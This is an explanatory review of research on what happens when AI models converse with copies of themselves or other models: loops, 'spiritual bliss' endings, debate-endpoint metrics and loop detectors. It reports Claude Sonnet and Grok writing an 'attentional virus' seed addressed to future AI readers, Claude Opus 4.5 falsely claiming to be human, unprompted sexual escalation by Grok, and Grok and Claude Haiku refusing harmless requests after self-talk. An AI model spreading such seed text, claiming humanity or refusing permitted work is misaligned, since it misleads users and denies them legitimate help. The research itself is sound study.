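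When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they built systems. In one conversation, two copies wrote a career "Growth Contract" and revised it from version 3 to version 3.1. Each kept asking the other for details of its job. One pointed out that it did not have a job and asked the other to choose a field. The other chose engineering and proposed a list of projects.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast tended to break down into strings of loosely connected words. This happened even when one copy played a human user, which might have kept the conversation ordinary. The supposed user began by asking for help with pivot tables in Excel. Several turns later, both copies were shouting in capital letters about fantasy football, a video game, craft beer and their synthwave playlist. Unlike the conversations between copies of Claude, this one was full of subjects.

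Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. One copy modestly described itself as a tool, the other accused it of using modesty to avoid being vulnerable, and they spent several turns discussing whether either could be honest. They agreed to stop and sent each other empty messages. Then one remarked that exchanging silence was the final form of the same loop, and they said goodbye again.

Conversations between copies of other models ended less colorfully. A reader who repeated the experiment with OpenAI's older GPT-4o got plans for "stakeholder engagement" in one economic sector after another. The finished versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no single endpoint. Their conversations covered varied topics, and some got stuck in farewells, where each message had new images of harbors and tides but the same structure and sentiment.

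All five prompts are again requests to talk freely. A more informative run gave GPT-5.2 a topic, rock climbing. The copies began with sensible advice, then discussed why different gyms grade their routes differently. Soon they were writing and polishing a line that would calm an argument about grades. They ended in an exact loop, with both copies repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

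The conversation kept its opening topic to the end, just as the paraphrases that alternated between two forms were still about the filibuster. GPT-5.2 again turned a chat into a product and refined it until nothing was left to change. If both patterns hold generally, copies that start from different topics will do the same kind of work but produce different text.

The catalogue has only five main conversations per model, which is enough to reveal large contrasts, such as the one between GPT-5.2 and Grok, but too few for useful estimates of rates. If a model reached the same ending in all five conversations, the true rate of that ending could still be as low as 55 percent at 95 percent confidence.

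### A dispute about Claude Opus 4.5

A reader called wyatt_walls questioned whether the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because the copies appeared from the start to treat the exchange as one between two AI instances. The reader suspected that the runs had used a different prompt, which was still in the published code but switched off.

This detail matters because telling a model that it is talking to another AI practically gives it a topic. Without such a prompt, according to the same reader, smaller Claude models often struggle to accept that they are speaking to another Claude, and even Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes fails to realize it. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an undated blog post, describes similar confusion. Some pairs of Claude models argued that only one of them could be Claude, whereas copies of Claude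 Opus 4.6 soon concluded that they were probably two AIs and greeted whoever had set up the experiment.

The reader also objected that one odd ending, in which a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 said it had been a human facilitator all along, was a temporary slip and not an attractor. The copy's message opened with the label that marks a person's turn in Anthropic's chat format, and the model may have lost track of the format and continued the transcript as a piece of text. The other copy accepted the claim and asked a question, so the conversation would have continued if it had not reached the 30-turn limit.

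The catalogue's author replied that the claim to be human had appeared only once, though in a small number of runs, and agreed that the label might have caused it. They had also pasted the conversation into a new session and asked whether the model had been human. The model answered yes, but added that the setup had described a conversation between two AI instances. When asked directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said it was Claude.

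The reply does not show which system prompt the harness used. The model's remark about its setup fits the reader's suspicion, but it is weak evidence because the model falsely claimed to be human in the same answer. Until someone repeats the runs with a known prompt, the talk about AI self-awareness in these conversations may be due as much to the harness as to the model. The objection about the ending seems right, because one appearance just before the cut-off passes neither the arrival test nor the staying test.

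### Spiritual phases beyond Claude

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the bliss state in seven models from six companies. Each model had five conversations with a copy of itself, each starting with "Hello!" and running for 60 messages, 30 from each copy. The shared prompt told the copies they were AI agents talking to another AI agent and encouraged them to explore any topic "that calls to you".

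The researchers tracked the conversations on a six-phase scale: ordinary, task-like exchanges; reflection on the conversation; philosophy; gratitude; spiritual language; and finally symbols and near-silence. They counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Two copies of Gemini ended by sending each other the single word "Presence", and two copies of Qwen repeated a short poem about quiet with small changes. The other three models, Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly remained in earlier phases. However, at least one conversation from Grok 4.3 or GPT-4.1 nano ended in bliss. The six models other than Claude Haiku 4.5 had 30 conversations, 21 of which ended that way, and the first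 four models account for at most 20 of those.

These results are good evidence that the behavior is not limited to Anthropic's models, but the measurement has problems. The scale comes from Recursive Labs, which published it online in 2025 without peer review. Recursive Labs sorted conversations with fixed rules and human review, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues used two Claude models, both among the seven under study. One judged whole transcripts, and the other judged a moving window of 14 messages.

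The judge's instructions describe the bliss attractor and require it to place each conversation in one of six phases, with no option for a conversation that has gone somewhere else. In the sample from Grok 4.3, two copies made up developments in a lawsuit over a flood and opened message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch". The judge placed this conversation in phase one, "initialization", though it looks at least as stuck as the spiritual ones. The sample from GPT-4.1 nano ends with the copies offering to help each other lay out a PDF, which the judge labeled "gratitude emergence". A conversation with a low score therefore did not become spiritual, but it may still have reached another endpoint.

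The criteria for the last phase are also loose. Short messages and repeated symbols count towards it, but ordinary farewells have these too. The researchers tried to exclude ordinary farewells by requiring a sustained stretch at phase four or above before the final repetition. But phase four is only gratitude, so a warm and very long goodbye could still qualify.

Two findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear to conflict. Anthropic found that the bliss ending had vanished by the 4.5 generation, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss phases early on. They probably disagree more about what counts as the bliss state than about what the model does. Sonnet 4.5's sample conversation ends in "peaceful silence and deep recognition" and the word "Complete", with no infinity symbols or capitalized affirmations, so Anthropic could have classified it as a different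 ending. The prompts also differed, and an invitation to follow what "calls to you" may have encouraged a spiritual tone.

A small extra test provides the paper's most useful evidence about the size of the basin. All five conversations between copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss when the first message was "Hello!", but none of three did when the first message was an arithmetic problem and the prompt stayed the same. Three conversations are few, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt. Their own results count against this, since three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the state and changing one message kept a bliss-prone model away from it.

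For most models, the five conversations took similar paths, but for Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano, each conversation took a different one. Grok's flood lawsuit may therefore be a case of lock-in, as in a Pólya urn, and two copies that happened to start on another subject could have become just as stuck on it.

### Which of these endpoints are harmful

Most of the endings above are odd or useless. Two copies that send each other emoji, refine a plan nobody will use or fail to end the conversation waste computing power, and an unattended harness could run up a large bill, but the content hurts nobody. The drift into Zen verse cut short a criminal plan, but it would also ruin a legitimate task that someone was relying on.

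The clearest exception is sexual content. An analysis published with the February catalogue reports escalating pornographic content in conversations between copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, particularly in two of the five. The prompts contained no request for it. The catalogue's author described this as unusual and mostly specific to Grok, but had not systematically searched the other models for it. Two conversations out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. The analysis also does not show that the conversations settled on this content, since escalation can be a passing stage.

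Claude Opus 4.5 falsely claimed to be human without any instruction to play a role, then repeated the claim to the researcher. This single case looks like a mistake about formatting, but the claim persisted when it was copied into a new session, a small example of how the text of a run can carry an error from one copy to another. Such a claim would matter more outside an experiment, where someone might believe it.

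Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether a conversation that ends harmlessly can still make a model more willing to do harm afterwards. They placed a finished conversation in a model's context and then sent it harmful requests, such as how to spread a disease in secret. The share of safe answers did not fall. It rose clearly for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, modestly for Grok 4.3 and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 nano. The Claude models were already close to the maximum.

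The rise was larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but these came mostly from different models than the rest, so the spiritual content may not be the cause. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a long conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers less common. There were side effects in other models. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of a survey about worldviews without the conversation in its context, but declined all of them with it. It explained that the conversation had established how little it could know about itself. In these tests, the endpoint of a conversation affected how the models handled the next task, mostly by making them more cautious.

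All this evidence is about common endings, and researchers could easily have missed a rare one. An ending that occurs once in a thousand conversations has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 200, and a more than 99 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of five. The copies could also only write text, which gave them few ways to do damage, so their harmless endings are weak evidence about what the same models would settle into if they had tools, money or access to other people's computers.

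## Measuring endpoints, and what happens when different models meet

People or AI judges read transcripts to identify most of the endings described so far, and two readers can disagree about whether a long, warm goodbye counts as spiritual bliss. Ko and Geiping instead represented the end of each debate as a point in space, so they could measure the distance between different models' endpoints and how far a model moves from its usual endpoint when it debates a different model.

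### From a debate to a point

Each debate has a supporter and an opponent, and the 20 topics range from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. In the debate about free college tuition, the system prompt places both speakers in an online discussion forum. It gives one the belief that free tuition would reduce student debt and the other the belief that it would waste public money. A neutral message then opens the debate.

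Each response's embedding is a list of 384 numbers that act as coordinates, and similar responses lie close together. Two debates about zoos would end near each other whichever models took part, because they share a topic. Ko and Geiping therefore centered the coordinates by topic, subtracting the average for each topic from the responses on it. The centered coordinates show how a response differs from others on the same topic, for instance in tone or line of argument.

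The main study covers seven models, most of them small: Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron. The appendix adds results for Claude Opus. Averaging the two roles gives each model one endpoint per topic from its debates with itself, and these endpoints form a cloud.

### Does each model have its own region?

To test whether the clouds are distinct, Ko and Geiping compare each model with the nearest other model. They average the squared distance over every pair of endpoints, one from each model, and divide by the first model's spread, which is the average squared distance of its endpoints from their center. The ratio is above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08. They interpret this as evidence that even the nearest other model is farther away than the model's own spread.

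However, this score can never fall below 1. If the two clouds have spreads W₁ and W₂ and their centers are a distance d apart, the average squared distance between them is always

W₁ + W₂ + d²

Dividing by W₁ gives 1 + (W₂ + d²)/W₁. Two identical clouds would score 2, which is more than Grok 4.1 and Nemotron scored, so a value above 1 is not evidence of separation.

The appendix also has a center-based score, which uses the distance from the other model's endpoints to the model's own center. It equals (W₂ + d²)/W₁, so it is always 1 lower than the first score, and identical clouds would score 1. It has the same flaw, but we can use it to calculate the distance between the centers. Gemini Flash has a spread of 0.072 and a center-based score of 3.08 against GPT-4o mini, whose spread is 0.143. Multiplying 0.072 by 3.08 and subtracting 0.143 gives a squared distance of about 0.078. Starting from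 GPT-4o mini's score gives the same result.

If the two models had the same center and the topics were independent samples, random variation over 20 topics would produce a squared distance of about 0.011. The measured value is seven times that. For Grok 4.1 and Nemotron, which are each also closest to Gemini Flash, it is about five times the chance level. The models do differ, although the headline score would have shown a difference even if they didn't.

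The F-ratio, also in the appendix, is a better measure. It divides the variance between the models' centers by the spread within one model, so it would be close to 0 if all the clouds were the same.

| Model | Own spread | F-ratio | Change in spread from turn 1 to the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.07 | 4.10 | −40% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 2.14 | −13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 2.06 | −37% |
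| Claude Haiku | 0.30 | 0.98 | +49% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 0.94 | +48% |
| Nemotron | 0.37 | 0.79 | +51% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 0.77 | +31% |
| Claude Opus | 0.57 | 0.51 | +159% |

The variance between centers is 0.295 and the average spread is 0.287, so once topic is removed, about half of the variation in endpoints comes from which model was speaking. This large effect is good evidence that each model has a recognizable way of ending a debate. A more direct test would use a classifier to guess which model wrote a text, as *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) does for runs of 1,000 rounds.

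A model can have a recognizable style without having an attractor, which should draw different runs together. In five of the eight models, debates on different topics were farther apart at the end than at the beginning. This comparison is doubtful, because six models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, which suggests that the turn-1 figure describes only the shared opening messages. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are the best candidates for an attractor, because their clouds were tight and shrank. For Claude Opus, the data fit a broad family of endings that still depend on the topic.

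### How to measure a partner's influence

The same-model debates also provide the baseline for mixed pairs. For each topic, Ko and Geiping draw a line from model A's same-model endpoint to B's, then look at where A ends up when it debates B.

- **Pull** is how far A has moved along the line towards B's endpoint, as a fraction of the line's length.
- **Off-axis drift** is how far A has moved sideways from the line, divided by the same length.
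- **Contraction** is the percentage by which the gap between the two models is smaller than the gap between their own endpoints.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that A's own endpoint is (0,0) and B's is (4,0). When they debate, A ends at (1,2) and B at (2,2). A has moved one of the four units towards B's own endpoint, so its pull is 0.25, and two units sideways, so its drift is 0.5. B has moved halfway towards A's own endpoint, so its pull is 0.5. The gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 1, a contraction of 75 percent. Ko and Geiping call the difference between the two pulls "dominance", so A dominates B by 0.25.

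In 384 dimensions, pull is (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|². Here a and b are model A's and model B's own endpoints, and m is where A ended in the mixed debate. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

### Which models moved

Across 17 pairings, mixed pairs ended an average of 23.6 percent closer together than the models' own endpoints. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68 percent of their gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 appear twice, once in each order, and their gap shrank by similar amounts, 9 and 12 percent. A different embedding model gave an average of about 27 percent and a broadly similar ranking of pairs.

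The order of averaging matters more. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints across topics before comparing them, contraction rose to 44 percent, and a different model appeared dominant in 7 of the 17 pairings. They rely on the topic-by-topic figures, which is better because averaging first cancels out real differences between debates.

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266. It clearly dominated four of its five partners, and the result against the fifth, Qwen 3.5, was too close to call. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with a pull of 0.665, and Ko and Geiping describe it as especially malleable. But its only partner was GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same company, so its figure may not hold for other pairings.

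Random variation can also look like pull. Suppose chance puts A's own endpoint for some topic unusually far from B's. A's next debate on that topic will probably end closer to A's average, and therefore closer to B, even if B has no influence. In the extreme case, two identical models that ignored each other would have an expected pull of about 0.5. The size of this bias depends on how much repeated debates on the same topic vary, and Ko and Geiping repeated only a few debates.

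This bias raises pull, and Claude Haiku's pull was low anyway, so the evidence for its resistance is more convincing than the evidence for the other models' malleability. Contraction is also more reliable, because random variation widens the gap between the models' own endpoints about as much as the gap between their mixed endpoints.

Ko and Geiping did test off-axis drift against a baseline. The average drift was 0.82, and it was still 0.75 when they replaced each mixed endpoint with the same model's own endpoint from a different topic. A change of topic alone therefore produces more than nine tenths as much drift. This is little evidence that mixed pairs end up somewhere new, although an embedding can fail to capture novelty that a reader would notice at once.

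### Habits transfer more easily than opinions

To find out what the movement consisted of, Ko and Geiping had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b score every turn for traits such as agreement and flattery.

Claude Haiku's strongest tendency was to comment on the conversation itself. When it debated itself, such comments rose from about 7 percent of its argument in the first turns to 48 percent in the last. When other models debated Claude Haiku, the share of these comments in their arguments was on average 15 percentage points higher than when they debated themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash praised the insight and began analyzing the conversation too.

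Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini made their partners more flattering, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate on school uniforms, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini began with mild appreciation and ended by thanking each other for their inspiring commitment, with almost no argument left. Other habits spread too. Partners of Grok 4.1 agreed less than usual, and partners of Nemotron became pushier.

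Opinions behaved differently. After every turn, the models rated their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had been given, and some GPT models assigned to oppose ended up more supportive. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. When copies of one model talked without assigned sides, their ratings settled at a level typical of that model rather than moving to extremes.

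Two models can share a tone and still disagree. In some debates, Grok 4.1's responses grew more similar to its partner's while their ratings stayed apart. An embedding alone is also a poor detector of harm, because an endpoint that recommends a dangerous policy can be close to one that rejects it.

The study's narrow setting limits how far its results generalize. Every conversation was a debate, and nearly all the models were small ones sold for cheap, high-volume use. Larger models working on a task could influence each other more or less than these did.

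### Claude Sonnet, Grok and an invented color

The February 2026 catalogue of self-conversations also includes a few conversations between different models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked Grok 4.1 Fast to describe a color it had never seen. Grok named it "synchroil", from "sync" and "roil". The two models treated it as the color of recognition between AIs, made vows to honor it and performed a "rite of encoding".

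They then wrote text meant to spread to other models. Claude Sonnet produced "SYNCHROIL SEED v2.0", which it described as an "attentional virus", and claimed that any intelligence reading the transcript would inherit a debt to the color. Grok answered with its own version, addressed to whoever encountered it next.

Several turns later, Claude Sonnet wrote that the models were now only reworking their own outputs, and suggested stopping before the idea wore out. The catalogue's author comments that Grok did not care, but Grok's reply accepted this assessment and agreed that the myth should give way to truth. The conversation continued anyway, with both models sending each other a wave emoji between two black squares and the words "Synchroil rests."

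Claude Sonnet correctly identified the loop, but it wrote its warning in the loop's vocabulary and had no way to end the run. Training a model to detect that it is in a loop may therefore achieve little unless the model can also end the run.

The conversation seems to combine the two models' habits: Grok's piled-up invented language and the near-silent ending common in Claude's self-conversations. The color looks new, and that would be hard to detect with the off-axis measure. But this is one conversation, and another run with the same pair might have produced a different myth or none. The catalogue also has no record of anyone giving the seed to a fresh model, so although the seed describes contagion, there is no evidence that it spreads.

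### When two models repeat each other word for word

Mixed pairs can also fall into plain repetition. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, neither of which was trained as a chat assistant. Each model read only the other's latest output and continued it with up to 50 tokens. The 50 starting sentences came from news articles, novels, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o.

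Within 25 exchanges, 35 of the 50 conversations had fallen into a repetitive loop. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with a list of local places the speaker liked to go: the grocery store, the pharmacy, the post office. The starting points varied, so this is good evidence that the pair reaches some kind of repetition from many of them, but weaker evidence that it reaches any particular repeated text. Maiti and colleagues did not run either model with a copy of itself, so we can't tell from their results whether mixing the models made loops more or less common.

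Maiti and colleagues built a simple detector that compares each output with the one before and reports a loop if the distance between them stays below a cut-off for three outputs in a row. Distance between embeddings gave the clearest signal. They chose the cut-offs by comparing the results with conversations they had labeled by hand, so the detector's accuracy on new conversations is uncertain. Like Tacheny's test for clusters, it would miss a loop that alternates between two very different messages.

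### Compression as a cheap detector

A file compression program can find such alternations. Programs like gzip replace repeated strings with short references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. Suppose a varied transcript of 30,000 characters compresses to 10,000, a ratio of 3. Another transcript of the same length that only repeats its first 6,000 characters might compress to a little over 2,000, a ratio of about 14.

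*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses this ratio to measure how varied a model's arguments are. It notes that comparing every pair of texts becomes impractically slow with only a few hundred texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which presents a software package for such measures, describes the ratio the other way round, as compressed size over original size, so the direction needs checking.

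A reader of the February catalogue compressed its transcripts with a program called Brotli. Trinity Large, an Arcee AI model that often repeated itself word for word, had the highest compression ratio, 57. Several unfinished training versions of OLMo scored between 20 and 57, and most of the large commercial models scored between 9 and 16. For conversations between copies of one model, this ranking matches what a person sees in the transcripts.

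The mixed pairs' low compression ratios, 3 to 4, are not enough to support another reader's conclusion that these pairs have the richest conversations. The comparison did not control for the length or layout of the files, and *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) warns that text length distorts measures of diversity. The lowest ratio, 1.2, came from a small Llama model. Ordinary English compresses much better than that, so the file was probably almost empty. A fair test would cut all the transcripts to the same length and remove everything the models did not write.

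Compression also responds to wording rather than meaning, so the copies of OLMo that exchanged farewells with new images of harbors and tides each time could get a fairly normal ratio. Ko and Geiping found the opposite mismatch in their debates. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, successive turns came to share most of their wording, with overlap scores of 0.67 to 0.85 out of 1, but the similarity of their meaning stayed flat or fell. A monitor would need to track both wording and meaning. It could use compression to catch verbatim loops with very little compute, and reserve embeddings or an AI judge for the rest.

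### Does a settled run come back?

None of these measures shows whether a run would return to its endpoint after a disturbance. Kaplanski's experiments with inserted text are still the best evidence on this, but they show how easily the result changes with what the experimenter counts.

A run that leaves its old cluster may not settle in a new one. After 400 tokens in the shortened context, 36 percent of runs had escaped their old cluster, but fewer than half of those (about 16 percent of all runs) ended in the cluster the insertion had first moved them to. Escape alone might be enough for someone trying to correct a harmful loop, but an attacker trying to steer a run to a chosen behavior would need the run to stay in the new cluster.

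The length of the run also affects the measured endpoint. When the harness kept the whole history, 51 percent of runs stayed in the new cluster after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, but only 32 percent did after 2,000. When Kaplanski let the runs continue for another 50 steps, this drop shrank by 73 percent, to a size that chance could explain. Part of the original drop arose because the "new cluster" was measured while the inserted text still dominated the context. Most studies of self-conversation stop after 20 or 30 turns, so some of the endpoints they report may also be temporary.

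Loops that keep only the latest output need a different test. If the experimenter overwrites that output, the run changes almost every time, but only because the old text is gone. When Kaplanski showed the model the new text for one step without saving it as the next state, only 12 to 32 percent of runs changed cluster. An agent that works from a rewritten summary could look easy to redirect for the same reason, when someone has simply replaced the summary.

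A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong tried to map one model's attractors and test their stability. DeepSeek V3 was given each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats with language models and asked which part of it felt "most alive right now". Four methods of sorting the answers all produced five clusters. A simple classifier given only the conversation predicted the answer's cluster moderately well, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

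The experiment did not test stability, since the author collected only one answer per conversation and did not insert anything or let the run continue. One reader also objected that the clusters might come from the emotional wording of the question, and suggested asking for a plain description of the model's processing to see if the clusters still appeared. The content of the conversations clearly affected the clusters too. About a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, and DeepSeek V3 had a corresponding "sensual" cluster, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

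Still, these 1,000 conversations are far more varied than the handful of open-ended prompts in most self-conversation experiments, and they did not all lead to one state. The same model gave different kinds of answer after different conversations, and the kind of answer was partly predictable from the input. If harmful states depend on the input in the same way, a company could screen incoming conversations for those likely to cause them, and the copies of the model most at risk would be those that had received similar inputs.

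## Why models reach these endpoints, and what changes them

Two copies of Claude Opus 4 in conversation drifted towards bliss, and two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted towards planning documents, although both pairs were invited to talk freely in much the same way. An explanation has to account for why such conversations settle at all and why different models settle on different things. Most proposed explanations deal with only one of the two.

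### Small biases that add up

The best-known explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten. His first example is image generation. If you ask ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph exactly, then keep feeding the result back in with the same request, the people in it end up as grotesque caricatures of Black people, whatever they looked like at the start. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a slight bias towards adding diversity, which is too small to notice in one picture but grows with every round.

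He thinks conversations work the same way. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and the model filled in the rest of that character as "kind of a hippie". Claude still stays on topic when asked about flatworm genetics, but when a conversation has no subject, the bias toward that character builds up from reply to reply.

A small bias in each reply can have a large effect if most of it carries over to the next. To use invented numbers, suppose each reply keeps a share r of the previous message's spiritual tone and adds 0.01 of its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tone then levels off at 0.01/(1 − r). If a user's questions keep pulling the conversation back, so that r is 0.5, the tone levels off at 0.02, which is unnoticeable. If r is 0.98, it reaches 0.5, and if r is 1, it rises to the top of the scale. A bias shared across runs acts like the drift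 in Friedman's urn, so it would bring separate runs to the same endpoint.

*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* includes a transcript that fits this account. Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 began with measured remarks about how language models work. Each then praised the other's latest metaphor and offered a grander one, starting with mirrors and moving on to a violin, a weather system and melting snowflakes. Claude called one metaphor "exquisite", said it was "completely captivated" by the next, and later said it was "reeling with recognition".

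In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers who ran such experiments, broadly accept the idea. Bowman had tried to steer conversations towards the dark, prophetic style of some AI dialogues on the internet, but they turned blissful instead. Fish was not surprised that two copies of a model would go to some extreme, but he was surprised that it was nearly always this one.

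Their interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other, the conversation should get more and more manic, but instead it calms down and ends in near-silence. Fish agreed that the conversations go through distinct phases, which simple amplification doesn't predict.

The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests revising the explanation so that each turn increases some other property, such as simplicity, self-reference, certainty or how hard a statement is to contradict. Near-silence is about as simple as a message can get, and "everything is one" is hard to contradict. But this revision makes the explanation harder to test, because one can nearly always find a property that peaks at the endpoint.

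### An assistant without a user

Alexander takes Claude's character as given, but the blogger nostalgebraist argues in the 2025 essay *the void* that much of it is missing. According to nostalgebraist, researchers first imagined the helpful AI assistant as a fictional character, and nobody properly defined who it was. The model has to fill the gap with patterns from human writing, its later training, and guesses about what such a character would be like.

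This gap could matter more when a model talks to itself, because a user normally gives the assistant something to do. Two copies of the assistant have no task, so they ask each other what they are, and neither has much of an answer. That would explain why they turn to consciousness so quickly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, as pure speculation, a more direct explanation for the spirituality: a guru is the ultimate assistant, so two assistants with nothing to do but help each other end up sounding like gurus.

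*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* also considers whether models prefer bliss and turn to it when there is no user to satisfy. One reader found support for this in Anthropic's report that Claude, after reading the transcripts, called the interactions joyous and thought they should continue. But as another participant replied, calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it. If the copies of Claude were following their preferences, we might expect them to write instructions for a cheap water filter, which is closer to the tasks Claude tends to choose.

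### Old habits and predictable text

Other explanations depend less on the model's character. Before developers train a model as an assistant, it continues whatever text it receives. A long conversation between two assistants is unlike most of what the model saw in its later training, so it might fall back on these earlier habits. The result could resemble the exchanges between untuned models that Maiti and colleagues connected, many of which ended in plain loops, such as a list of local shops.

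Another proposal is that training rewards a model for predicting the next token well, so two copies will make their conversation more and more predictable until only repetition or silence is left. This would answer Collier's objection, but learning to predict text is different from learning to write predictable text. A model that predicted human writing perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, would write text as varied as its training data. The proposal also doesn't explain why the conversations end on the subjects they do, because "Grades are local" repeated forever is just as predictable as silence.

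The most general explanation is that any model's output will become less varied if the model reads mostly its own text. More than one explanation can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Each model goes to its own extreme, and an outside subject holds it back |
| Missing user | The copies talk about themselves or about helping, and a user with a task prevents this |
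| Return to untuned habits | The endpoint resembles raw text from the internet, and more tuning makes it rarer |
| Drift to predictable text | Output entropy falls from turn to turn, whatever the subject |
| Effect of reading one's own output | One model alone also settles, and changes of character don't prevent it |

### OLMo at successive stages of training

The February 2026 catalogue tested the idea that models return to their untuned habits on OLMo, whose developer publishes checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Each checkpoint had five conversations with itself, in the same setup as the commercial models.

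The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. At step 1,000, the copies sent each other the same list of an assistant's duties, followed by a growing chain of postscripts ("P.P.P.S. And remember, I'm always here!"). By step 6,000, they were sending whole paragraphs of polite remarks. All five conversations locked into exact loops in which the copies thanked each other and offered help.

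The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more probable. After this stage, the conversations were much more varied. They included a programming tutorial, plans for a festival about artificial general intelligence, and a fantasy story in which glowing grass brings back people's memories.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. At steps 50 and 500, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the light organs of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short meditative exchanges. One copy wrote "(Just being. Together.)" and the other answered "(I listen. I wait. I am.)". The finished model had no consistent endpoint, though some conversations between its copies still ended this way.

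These results count against the idea that models return to their untuned habits in long runs. The exact loops consisted of stock assistant phrases that the model had learned in tuning, and they became more complete as fine-tuning went on. The meditative exchanges appeared after further training. However, the earliest version tested had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so there is no untuned OLMo for comparison. The results also weaken the part of Alexander's account that depends on Claude's personality, since a model from another developer reached a similar state.

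Five conversations per checkpoint can establish an all-or-nothing change, but not much about smaller ones. Suppose two checkpoints have the same true rate of meditative endings, and five of their ten conversations end that way. A split of five to none would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen about 21 percent of the time. Four out of five is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the universal loops ended after supervised fine-tuning, but weaker that meditation increased during reinforcement learning. Both results come from one family of models, so the same training stage could have a different effect in others.

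### Changing the prompt, the subject and the roles

The catalogue also includes an attempt to steer GPT-5.2 away from its endpoint with a system prompt. The prompt contained nine prohibitions, including bans on designing systems, numbering versions, writing code and discussing how AI systems think, along with an instruction for the copies to talk as a person would.

The two copies started well, discussing how people can be busy but dissatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose two words from a menu so it could prescribe a single ten-minute action. The conversation ended with rules for writing a rough paragraph, including what the second sentence must contain and what to call the file. GPT-5.2 had stopped using the forbidden formats but was still writing procedures. This is only one conversation, and the prompt was itself a long list of rules, which may have encouraged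 the copies to write more rules.

Giving the copies a subject as well as the prohibitions worked better. In three runs about climbing, they stayed on the subject, and the author reports no loop like the one about grades. They still analyzed climbing like engineers, tracing how a slipping foot overloads a hand. They also wrote as though they had bodies, perhaps because they had been instructed to talk like a person. One described itself as "usually a 'freeze and fix' person".

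Having one copy play a user did not restore ordinary conversation, which suggests that the missing user is not the whole explanation. Grok's conversation still broke down into shouting about fantasy football. In Claude's, the pretend user moved from a spreadsheet to a long farewell, in which the two copies exchanged hearts and one wrote the stage direction "the laptop closes". But a copy playing a user doesn't need the spreadsheet, so it has no reason to return to it. Opening with an actual problem seems to keep a conversation on topic better, as with the arithmetic question that kept DeepSeek V4 Flash out of bliss.

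The last variation was a simulated forum that used prompts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After about 20 turns, Claude agents were describing their thread as a small proof of collective consciousness and repeating the phrase "one late-night conversation at a time". Moving from a private chat to a forum did not prevent the drift, although forum prompts may also invite talk about being an AI. The author notes that posts about consciousness are among the most popular on Moltbook.

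### When the copies can leave

In a simpler change, Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation. They usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage.

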